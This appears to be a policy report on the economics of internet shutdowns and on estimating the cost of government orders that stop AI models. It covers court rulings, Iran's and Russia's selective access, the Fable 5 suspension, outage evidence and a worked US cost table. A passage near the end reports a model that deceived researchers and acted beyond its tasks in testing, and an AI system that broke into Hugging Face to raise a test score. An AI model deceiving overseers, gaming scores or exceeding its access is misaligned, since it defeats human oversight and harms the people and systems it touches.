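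Officials defended a shutdown in Delhi in October 2026 on legal grounds, and economic loss played no reported part in the argument. The central government suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within 4 kilometres of Raisina Hill, where the main government buildings stand, before a protest against the head of the Election Commission. Activists had already obtained a Supreme Court order about restrictions around the protest, and the court issued contempt notices when a petition alleged that the authorities had disobeyed that order. IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) reports that the government called the suspension proportionate, stressed its short duration and small area, and asked the court to change its order so that officials could suspend the internet when the law's safeguards allowed it.

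### Court rulings and public anger

Courts have stopped or condemned several African shutdowns, mostly without considering cost. In July 2026, Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a telecommunications decree that had given the regulator powers to suspend services and monitor communications, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026). The council held that only parliament could create powers that restrict fundamental rights.

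In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that the state security minister had no authority to order the shutdown then under way during protests over fuel prices. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has ruled against Togo for a three-day shutdown in 2017, against Nigeria for suspending Twitter for seven months, and against Guinea for restrictions in late 2020. In the Guinean case the court required a restriction to be necessary and proportionate as well as legal. The additional requirements matter because a president with a majority in parliament can usually get a law passed to authorize a restriction.

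The ECOWAS rulings came about three years after the Togolese and Guinean shutdowns, too late to end them. They could still influence future decisions about shutdowns, particularly if courts award money. In the Togolese case, the court ordered compensation only for the applicants. If a court made a government compensate everyone who lost income, the treasury would bear most of the national cost instead of just the lost tax. That would be enough to deter the threatened president in the earlier example.

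Public protest can end a shutdown faster than a court can. On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. On 8 September large crowds of mostly young people protested against the block and corruption, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

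The economic loss was tiny by comparison. Nepal's GDP is about $43 billion, so using West's 0.23 percent, losing all free online services for four days would have cost the country about $1 million before any multiplier. Small traders who sold through Facebook had a reason to join the protests, so cost may have added to the anger. But people were already angry about corruption before the block, and the killings made them angrier, so even Nepal's reversal is weak evidence about what an app block alone would provoke.

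Fear of public anger can also stop a shutdown before it begins. In 2016 Ghana's police chief suggested banning social media on election day, and the government rejected the idea after what the Wilson Center's *Internet Shutdowns during Elections* calls a storm of criticism. Such cases become known only when an official proposes the shutdown publicly. Other leaders have presumably dropped similar plans in private after seeing what happened in Nepal, but nobody can count them.

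### Selective access in Iran and Russia

Iran's government knew roughly what its second 2026 shutdown would cost. The communications minister had published an estimate on 26 January, equal to about 3.4 percent of daily GDP, and the authorities cut the internet again a month later. Iran's cross-border traffic stayed below 1 percent of its earlier level for nearly all of the next 52 days, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*.

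Businesses then raised the cost with officials in person, at a meeting that Iran's Chamber of Commerce held on 12 April for people from the government, parliament and private companies. Afshin Kolahi, whose estimates of the damage are among the highest, compared each day's loss to the price of four bridges like one that US air strikes had recently damaged. He asked what cost-benefit analysis anyone had done before the decision to shut down the internet. The shutdown continued for another six weeks, although a ceasefire had begun on 8 April.

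Two of the four conditions from the beginning of the report therefore held in Iran: the cost was large, and at least one minister knew it. The people who decided bore little of the cost, or thought wartime security was worth more. Pressure from business may have hastened the partial restoration in May, but the end of the bombing may have done so too.

The authorities responded to business losses by letting some users back online. They kept favoured institutions, companies and individuals connected from the start, and later sold business owners and academics a connection like the one they had before the shutdown, through a scheme called Internet Pro. Critics called this a class-based internet.

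Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for the Guilds Chamber, pointed out that an online seller with a working connection earns nothing if its customers are still offline. Internet Pro helps an exporter who emails foreign buyers much more than a shop that sells to people in Tehran. The scheme may also have weakened the campaign for reopening, because a company that has bought access has less reason to complain.

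During its frequent mobile shutdowns, Russia in principle lets anyone with a phone reach a list of approved Russian services, rather than approving particular users. The digital ministry published the first list in September 2025 and later added to it. The first list included government portals, the search company Yandex, large online marketplaces, the social network VKontakte and the state-backed messaging app Max. Access Now disputes the official claim that the shutdowns protect against drones, because drones do not strictly need mobile internet and many shutdowns affected places with no drone attacks.

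Approving sites avoids the problem that Omidvar described, since buyer and seller can both use the same marketplace. The national loss is smaller, and much of it falls on businesses whose sites aren't approved. A customer who can't load a small shop's website may order from an approved marketplace instead. The shop loses a sale, but measured GDP barely changes. An estimate of lost output would miss this transfer, though it may be one of the larger effects of the policy.

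Russia has continued the shutdowns even though its list did not prevent the anger in Moscow or state companies' return to landlines. The list helps only if operators apply it correctly everywhere, and much work depends on services that are not on it.

### Whether cost changes the form of shutdowns

These cases suggest that cost affects how governments shut down the internet more than whether they do. In a 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein predicted that blackouts would become less common as governments blocked particular sites and services more precisely. If that happens, shutdowns would cost less per day while their number kept rising.

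The evidence on blackouts contradicts his prediction so far. Vodafone reports 47 percent more hours of full blackout in 2025 than in 2024. Hours of more precise blocking, aimed at single social media platforms, rose faster, by 66 percent, but this blocking did not replace blackouts. Afghanistan, Tanzania and Iran imposed national blackouts between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

The Internet Society says that regional shutdowns, which make up 55.8 percent of its records, last longer than national ones because they limit the economic and reputational damage. Conflict is at least as good an explanation, since 14 of the 20 longest shutdowns were regional and nearly all of those accompanied armed conflict or severe instability in the region.

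Service blocks better support the idea that lower costs let a restriction last. China has blocked Google, Facebook and YouTube since before 2019, when the Internet Society's records begin. Chinese companies provide similar services, so a shop that can't use Facebook can advertise elsewhere. But those companies also censor and monitor users for the government, so Chinese leaders would have reason to prefer them regardless of the economic effects.

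The same difficulty affects Iran. In 2011 its government was already claiming to be building the means to disconnect the public from the global internet, according to Howard and colleagues. This was long before anyone had published an estimate of the cost of a shutdown there. A domestic network makes a shutdown cheaper, but it also gives the state more control over what people read. Better blocking technology and court rulings on proportionality can also push governments towards narrower shutdowns.

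Researchers could separate these motives by looking at whom a government exempts from shutdowns after an expensive one. If cost matters, it would probably exempt the businesses that lost the most money, even those without political connections. If control matters more, it would probably exempt loyal users and services it can monitor. Internet Pro fits both explanations, because Iran sold access to businesses broadly but kept the power to decide who qualified.

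A cheaper form of shutdown can do more harm in total if it lasts longer. Suppose a blackout costs 4 percent of daily GDP and a government can afford five days of it, for a total loss of 20 percent of one day's output. If approved sites and a working domestic network lower the cost to 1 percent, the government may keep the restriction for 60 days, and the loss rises to 60 percent of one day's output. People outside the approved list would also be offline for twelve times as long. Pressure over cost could therefore lengthen shutdowns by making them cheaper.

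### Proposals to make cost count

In September 2026 Vodafone proposed rules that would require governments to weigh the cost of a shutdown before ordering one. A government could order a shutdown only if it had a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim, robust evidence that the shutdown was necessary to counter a specific and credible threat, and no less restrictive alternative. The expected benefits would also have to outweigh the social, economic and security harms.

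The framework also calls for written orders, independent oversight, regular reviews, a right to challenge the order in court, and public reports on whether the measure worked. Vodafone's head of external affairs, Joakim Reiter, said blanket shutdowns are never proportionate, so the balancing test would in practice apply to narrow ones. The framework is one company's proposal, and no government has to follow it.

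The estimated benefit of a shutdown is likely to decide most cases. In the earlier example of the district facing a possible riot, a three-day shutdown was worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a riot by more than about three percentage points. Under Vodafone's rules the official would have to produce evidence for that effect, and Schiller's study of India found that shutdowns were followed by more riots than there would otherwise have been. Because evidence on both sides is thin, most shutdowns would fail the test if officials had to prove their case, and most would pass if the burden fell on their opponents.

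The result also depends on the cost method. If the official used the percentage from the NetLoss example, the same shutdown would appear to cost about $5,000 instead of $660,000, and reducing the risk by 0.025 percentage points would be enough to justify it. A workable rule would have to specify the method in advance and assign the calculation to a body other than the ministry that wants the shutdown, such as a statistics office or central bank. Publishing payment records afterwards would show whether the estimate was right.

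Lenders and donors could change the decision by making the government bear more of the cost, even if the national loss stayed the same. The threatened president in the earlier example expected to gain $10 million from a blackout and lose $3 million in tax. Suppose a donor had promised his government a $50 million grant on condition that it did not shut down the internet. The blackout would stop being worthwhile if he thought there was more than a 14 percent chance of losing the grant, since 14 percent of $50 million is $7 million, his net gain from the blackout.

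Such a condition has little effect on Iran or Russia, which sanctions have largely cut off from Western finance. Withdrawing a grant can also hurt the people whom the shutdown has already harmed. And a leader who expects to go to prison if he loses power may give up $50 million as readily as $3 million.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because governments often deny their shutdowns or don't acknowledge them. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports that the authorities acknowledged or justified only one of the several large shutdowns it lists from autumn 2025. During protests in Kenya in 2024, internet providers blamed a disruption on undersea cables, but the Internet Society considers it a likely shutdown. A lender could rely on traffic measurements instead of official statements, but it would need an independent body to distinguish deliberate shutdowns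 from accidental outages.

Telecom investors also have some influence. Freyburg and Garbe report that when Uganda ordered providers to block social media in February 2016, most complied but Vodafone Uganda's service kept working. They suggest that companies with owners in established democracies risk condemnation in those countries if they obey. But one provider can't keep a country online, and a government can revoke its licence. Investors have more leverage before they build a network, while the government still wants their money. They could ask for a licence that requires the government to put every shutdown order in writing and compensate the operator for lost revenue, so the treasury would bear part of the cost of each shutdown.

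## Estimating the cost of an AI shutdown

The methods for estimating the cost of an internet shutdown can also work for an AI shutdown, meaning an order that stops deployed AI models, or the computing they run on, for a sector or a whole economy. Besides daily GDP, the calculation requires the share of output that depends on the AI, how much of that work people can do some other way, how long the shutdown lasts, and how long restarting takes.

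loss = daily GDP × dependent share × (1 − share made up) × (days off + restart days)

The share of the loss that is made up covers work that moves to another model, work that people do themselves, and activity that they postpone. Each restart day counts as one more full day without AI, so six days at half capacity count as three restart days.

### What an order switches off

The closest case to an AI shutdown so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A cost estimate based on the wording of the order would have left out American users, who also lost access.

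The order covered very little of what Anthropic sells. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that all the company's other models would keep running. An order against the whole company would disrupt customers more, because they would need a contract with a different supplier and might have to rewrite their software for a different model.

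An order to close a group of data centres could cost more or less than that. If the AI companies have spare computers elsewhere, users may notice only slower answers. But the same buildings may also run systems for banks and online shops, which would lose money even if they don't use AI.

Stopping all advanced models would leave users with no close substitute only if every copy stopped running. Anyone with powerful enough computers can keep running an open-weight model, which is one that its developer has published for download. An estimator therefore has to decide whether "all models" includes those copies, and whether the government could find them.

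### How much output depends on AI

In early May 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI the previous winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

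Part of the apparent growth in this survey comes from a broader question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Surveys of senior executives find much higher rates, such as 78 percent of US firms, because they count any use of AI technology.

Adoption rates are a poor measure of how much firms depend on AI. They include both a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot and a company whose customer service would stop without AI. The ONS, the British statistics office, found that 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but that only 10 percent of those firms used it extensively. In the United States, 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

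Firms can also underestimate their own use of AI. In Britain, 55 percent of employees use AI for work or education. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* notes that many employees use free chatbots even where company policy forbids it. A manager may not learn that a team depends on a chatbot until the chatbot stops working.

User numbers are even less informative. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but that total includes people asking for recipes or homework help. AI's share of a company's new code is also misleading. If AI writes 90 percent of it, a one-day shutdown delays some new features, but the software customers already use keeps running.

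A better starting point is the time AI saves. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows that generative AI saved 2.16 percent of all US work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62 percent a year earlier. The figure covers all workers, including those who don't use AI. If everyone lost AI overnight and worked the same hours, roughly 2 percent of the country's work would not get done.

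The figure comes from a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, described by The FRED Blog. Respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may spend some of the time saved on longer breaks, which would make the output lost in a shutdown smaller. But the survey doesn't count hours saved by automated systems that run overnight without a user, and it may also miss tasks that workers could not have done at all without AI.

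An elasticity for AI would have the same weakness as the internet elasticities. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) reports that productivity has recently grown faster in industries that use more AI. AI may have caused that growth, but productive industries may also be quicker to adopt AI. The paper also finds that firms' management practices are closely linked to adoption, and good management could raise productivity by itself.

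AI also adds to GDP through investment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. This spending does not belong in the estimate for a short stop, because builders would keep building data centres while the models were off. A long stop, or one that investors expect to recur, could lead companies to cancel projects. Even then, GDP would fall by less than the cancelled spending, since much of the equipment is imported.

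### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order, ending a suspension of about 18 days. The company's revenue shows that little of its business depended on the model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

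A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the lost sales. By August, Fable made up about 11 percent of what 70,000 companies in a US payments data set spent on Anthropic's tools. The same share of Anthropic's total revenue would be about $20 million a day, or $350 million over 18 days. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because customers could use Anthropic's other models instead, and Fable was only three days old when the order came.

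Six days after the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch revised its predictions for Anthropic in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, mainly because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on older models. The pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended. Investors now knew that the government could switch off a leading model at short notice. That risk resembles the "country risk" in CIPESA's formula for internet shutdowns, but a lower valuation isn't lost output, so it should not be added to GDP losses.

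Traffic data suggest that developers switched quickly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracks the text that developers send to hundreds of models through the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the order to 17.6 percent two weeks later. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 percent.

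*Quantitative Analysis* attributes most of Anthropic's lost share to GLM, but Z.ai had released a new and much cheaper model on 16 June, which would have attracted developers anyway. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by only 5 percent between those weeks and was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable's release, when Anthropic had 19.1 percent of a smaller total. These figures give no sign that much work stopped.

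Customers also did not get exactly the same service back. Anthropic added a safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed the blocked requests to an older model. It also took longer to restore Fable on other companies' cloud platforms. Estimates of restart time should therefore use the date customers regained their previous service, which may be later than the official end of an order.

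### Outages and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Accidental outages can show what happens when several suppliers fail together. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all went down on 3 September 2026. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, Claude had problems for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. The two outages overlapped for about an hour and a half in the late morning, US Eastern time. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause.

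Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. That is weak evidence of low dependence, because people can put off most work for an hour and a half, and ChatGPT was slow and unstable rather than off. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the loss. Researchers could compare hourly records of code submitted, customer calls answered and invoices sent that Thursday with records from the same hours on other Thursdays. If output fell and then rose above normal in the afternoon, the extra output would show how much of the lost work people had made up.

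Evidence on longer outages comes more from users' accounts than from measurements. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analysed Reddit discussions from the global ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and found that people relied on the chatbot emotionally as well as for practical tasks. People who post about an outage are probably more dependent on the chatbot than those who don't, so the discussions cannot show how much work stopped.

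The best-known test of a government block took place in Italy. At the end of March 2023 the country's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

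An earlier version of the same research found instead that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around blocks. The two versions used different samples and measures, so neither is a firm basis for a percentage estimate. Multiplying the first two days' loss by the length of the ban would have greatly overestimated the total loss.

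The Italian results are also a weak guide to the effects of a ban in 2026, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few companies had built it into their work. *AI and jobs* also summarises a later estimate that generative AI is associated with a 2.4 percent increase in programmers' output, measured by the number of changes they submit. That is close to the time savings in the US survey, though the models have improved greatly since then.

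Workers may keep some of the productivity they gained from AI after losing access to it. Customer service agents who lost their AI assistant during software outages still worked faster than they had before they first got it, which suggests they had learned from its advice. This lowers the cost of falling back on human workers, but only where they had been doing the work alongside AI.

### Failures of other computer systems

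A failure unrelated to AI models shows how long restarting can take. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but Delta Air Lines needed five days to return to normal and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Staff had to repair many machines by hand, and the airline had lost track of where its crews were.

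Delta calculated its loss from its own accounts. It lost about $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra costs, but saved $50 million on fuel. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud failures, used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Neither figure measures lost GDP. Some of Delta's passengers, for example, flew with other airlines, and an estimate for the whole country would have to subtract the revenue those airlines gained.

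On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps for most of a day. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million. This leaves out companies without a policy, and many policies pay nothing for the first several hours. Even though CyberCube made the estimate after the outage, the top of its range was 15 times the bottom.

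### A worked example for the United States

Suppose the US government stops all advanced AI models in the country for one working day. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year. A middle estimate runs as follows:

1. Daily GDP is $32 trillion ÷ 365, or about $88 billion.
2. If 2.2 percent of output depends on AI, in line with the hours saved, $1.9 billion is at risk.
3. If people make up half of the work by other means or after service returns, $970 million remains.
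4. If restarting costs the equivalent of half a day, the total is about $1.5 billion.

The low estimate assumes that output falls by a smaller percentage than hours worked, because machines and buildings remain in use. Economists often assume that 1 percent less labour lowers output by about 0.6 percent, which reduces the dependent share to 1.3 percent.

The high estimate allows for businesses that cannot operate without AI. Firms that use AI employ 32 percent of American workers. If a tenth of those workers are at firms that use it extensively, as the British survey might suggest, they make up 3.2 percent of all workers. If those firms stop completely and everyone else loses the time AI saves, the dependent share is about 5 percent.

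| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output that depends on AI | 1.3% | 2.2% | 5% |
| One day: share made up | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| One day: restart days | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One day: loss | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Thirty days: share made up | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Thirty days: restart days | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Thirty days: loss | $18 billion | $48 billion | $176 billion |

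The middle estimate of the loss from a thirty-day shutdown is 0.15 percent of a year's GDP, and the high estimate is 0.55 percent. The share of lost work that people later make up and the number of restart days are both guesses. In the table, that share is lower for a month than for a day, because people cannot work enough overtime to catch up on a month. But a month also gives companies time to hire temporary staff or go back to older software, so the share could be higher instead.

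The dependent share has the largest effect on the estimated loss from a thirty-day shutdown. Raising it from its low to its high value, with the other assumptions at their middle values, increases the loss from $28 billion to $109 billion. Varying the share made up in the same way gives a range of $32 billion to $64 billion, and varying the restart time gives $45 billion to $58 billion. For a one-day shutdown, the share made up matters about as much as the dependent share.

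The upper estimate of the dependent share is also uncertain. The 5 percent figure comes from a new British survey question, and ONS describes the answers as early indications. Each firm decided for itself what "extensively" means. Statistical offices could narrow the range by asking firms which activities would stop within an hour, a day or a week of losing AI, and how many employees still know how to do them without it.

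### Old errors in new estimates

The errors in estimates for internet shutdowns are just as easy to make for an AI shutdown. Treating the adoption rate as the share of output at risk would give a cost of $17 billion a day, which is 19.8 percent of $88 billion. Applying West's multiplier would raise that to $44 billion, half the country's daily output and about 30 times the middle estimate.

An estimate based on sellers' revenue, like the OECD's for Egypt, would be much lower. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, or about $290 million a day worldwide. Like the Egyptian figure, this leaves out the output that customers would lose.

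Old data cause larger errors in cost estimates for AI shutdowns than for internet shutdowns. The share of work hours that AI saves rose by a third in the year to early 2026, so an estimate made with the 2025 figure would be a quarter too low a year later. The middle estimate is probably already too low, because more capable models have come out since the first quarter of 2026. A new survey result comes out each quarter, so using the latest one is better than adding a fixed percentage every year, as NetBlocks did in COST.

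GDP leaves out most of what people gain from a free chatbot, as it does with other free services. But an accountant who loses access to one may produce less, which would reduce GDP even though the chatbot was free. The ONS is still working out how GDP should account for free AI tools and for systems that companies build for themselves.

An estimator also has to separate the effect of the order from that of whatever prompted it, such as a major cyberattack.

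### Why one model is cheap to stop and all models are not

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at the same time, and that some new models mainly took users from existing ones while others attracted new users. An app that already sends work to three models can move to the other two in minutes if one is shut down, but a hospital that has approved only one for patient records may need months. An average across all users would therefore understate the cost to some of them.

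*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that demand responds little to price. It concluded that models are not yet interchangeable, since many users pay extra for quality or reliability. Even so, a company that won't change models to save a few dollars may still change when its usual model is off. The cost of a shutdown depends on how much worse the next best model is, rather than on how much users prefer their usual one, which is what price data show.

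That difference may be small for most business tasks. Analysts and investors told Hammond that older models can handle most of what companies need, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending within weeks of its launch. But a weaker model may be no substitute when only the strongest one can find an error in a proof, or find a security flaw before an attacker does.

The cost therefore rises much faster than the amount of AI an order stops. Suppose one model does a tenth of the country's AI work, and 95 percent of that work can move to other models with no loss. With the middle dependent share, and ignoring any lost work that people make up themselves, stopping that model would cost about $10 million a day. Stopping all models would stop ten times as much AI work but cost $1.9 billion a day, about 200 times as much.

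The gap between the two costs can also widen over time. If dependence on AI doubled, stopping everything would cost $3.9 billion a day. Stopping the single model would still cost about $10 million a day if competition had meanwhile raised the share of work that can move to other models from 95 to 97.5 percent. A government that had stopped one model cheaply would therefore learn very little about the cost of stopping them all.

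Spare computing capacity limits how much work can move to competitors. If a company that handles 40 percent of AI use stops, its competitors would need to process two-thirds more work than before to replace it. They may not have enough computers, and their own customers could face delays. The estimate for one company should therefore include the slowdown at the others, and the 95 percent in the example would be much too high for a company of that size.

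When every model stops, only people and older software can take over. That is still possible in most places, because employers have not cut many jobs. Among British businesses that use AI to improve their operations, 63 percent reported no change in the number of staff and 6 percent reported a reduction. But staff can forget how to do tasks they leave to AI, and new employees may never learn them. If the share of work that people can make up fell from half to a quarter while dependence on AI doubled, the cost of a one-day shutdown would rise from $1.5 billion to $4.4 billion.

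## Judging whether dependence on AI makes governments less willing to shut it down

Growing dependence on AI raises the cost of an AI shutdown, but people disagree about how that will affect governments. Campaigners against internet shutdowns have long argued that officials will hesitate to switch off something their economy needs. If the same is true of AI, governments will issue fewer abusive orders, such as one that silences a chatbot before an election. But the same hesitation could stop a government from acting in a real emergency, for example when a model is helping attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that trillions of dollars of capital are lined up against even a slight slowdown. Dependence may also change little, because the people who order a shutdown can keep their own access, as Arnaudo and colleagues argued about rulers and the internet.

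### What the internet record suggests

The record of internet shutdowns offers little evidence that dependence on a technology deters governments from shutting it down. Governments ordered more shutdowns as their economies moved online, and shutdowns accompanied about a third of African elections both before and after 2016. Cost seems to have affected the form of shutdowns more than whether governments ordered them, as when Iran sold connections to businesses. Governments that want to restrict AI would probably also look for cheaper ways to do it, such as stopping one company's models or exempting favoured users.

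Past internet shutdowns provide less evidence about how governments act in emergencies, because few shutdowns were clearly justified. Iran's leaders accepted a heavy national loss in 2026, but they believed their own survival was at stake. Stopping a dangerous AI model would mainly protect the public, and if the order worked, nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

The decision rule for internet shutdowns compares a government's expected gain with the share of the cost it bears. To apply it to AI, suppose that stopping all advanced models for 30 days would cost the United States $48 billion, the middle estimate from the previous section, and would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point.

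1. The expected benefit to the country is $100 billion, about twice the cost.
2. Through lost tax and angry voters, the president feels a third of the cost, or $16 billion.
3. He expects credit for only a tenth of the benefit, or $10 billion, because voters rarely reward a politician for a disaster that didn't happen.
4. The $10 billion gain is less than the $16 billion cost, so he leaves the models running.

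If the country depended on AI half as much, his share of the cost would be $8 billion and he would give the order.

Now suppose the same president wants to stop one critical company's chatbot for the 30 days before an election. If the chatbot does a tenth of the country's AI work and users can easily switch, stopping it would cost the country $300 million, at the earlier estimate of $10 million a day. His share of that cost is a third, or $100 million, and he gets all of the political benefit.

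The president's shares and the size of the disaster are invented, but dependence raises the cost of stopping every model much more than the cost of stopping one. It therefore probably discourages a broad emergency stop more than it discourages targeted abuse. The problem is smaller when the danger comes from a single model, because stopping that model costs little.

### Stopping a model before or after release

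Before release, an AI model has no outside users, so stopping it costs its maker the money spent on training and the sales it hoped to make. The public also misses out on benefits, but nobody has to change how they work. Once businesses have built a model into their products and routines, stopping it interrupts existing work, and users know exactly what they have lost.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed that safety concerns were the reason (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, so no business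 had to replace anything. OpenAI presumably lost some sales, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic stopped at an even earlier stage. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

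Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), although other news may have contributed. The company kept selling its existing models.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had also paused its own training earlier in the year, after an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Companies chose all of these pauses themselves, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a government would do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the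 industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

Competition limits how long one company can stop developing AI, because it would lose ground commercially while its rivals went on building the technology it was worried about. Fudan University describes a report that proposes a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

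Governments can also act before release. According to DW, President Trump set up a voluntary framework at about the time of the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under it, developers offer advanced models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. If officials find a serious fault, the developer can fix it before any outside business depends on the model. But some faults only appear after millions of people have used a model, so early checks cannot replace the power to stop a model later.

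### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

The US government's attempt to stop using Claude tests whether dependence slows a withdrawal. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official warning in mid-February that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement". Later that month, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months.

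Dependence therefore did not prevent the order, though it probably gave the Pentagon more time. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model approved for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled in Fortune that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised they might have no alternative.

Werner (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use*, reports that the order required most other agencies to stop using Claude at once, but ExecutiveGov reports that the six-month period also applied to other agencies already using it. If ExecutiveGov is right, the immediate ban mainly affected agencies that used Claude little or not at all.

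Six months was too short. Jeans and Stone reported in March that Maven, Palantir's military platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But the same prompt can produce different results on a new model, so engineers have to test each workflow again.

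In September Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work, including all of Maven, had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month after its end-of-August target. iNews24, a Korean news outlet citing the BBC, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

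Smaller organisations started replacing Claude much sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten companies backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. They probably had less to rebuild, and they risked losing military contracts if they waited.

Nobody seems to have published the cost of the Pentagon's switch away from Claude. Michael told reporters that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he was defending a policy he had helped carry out. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from those systems, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison does not measure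 what the Pentagon lost in the switch.

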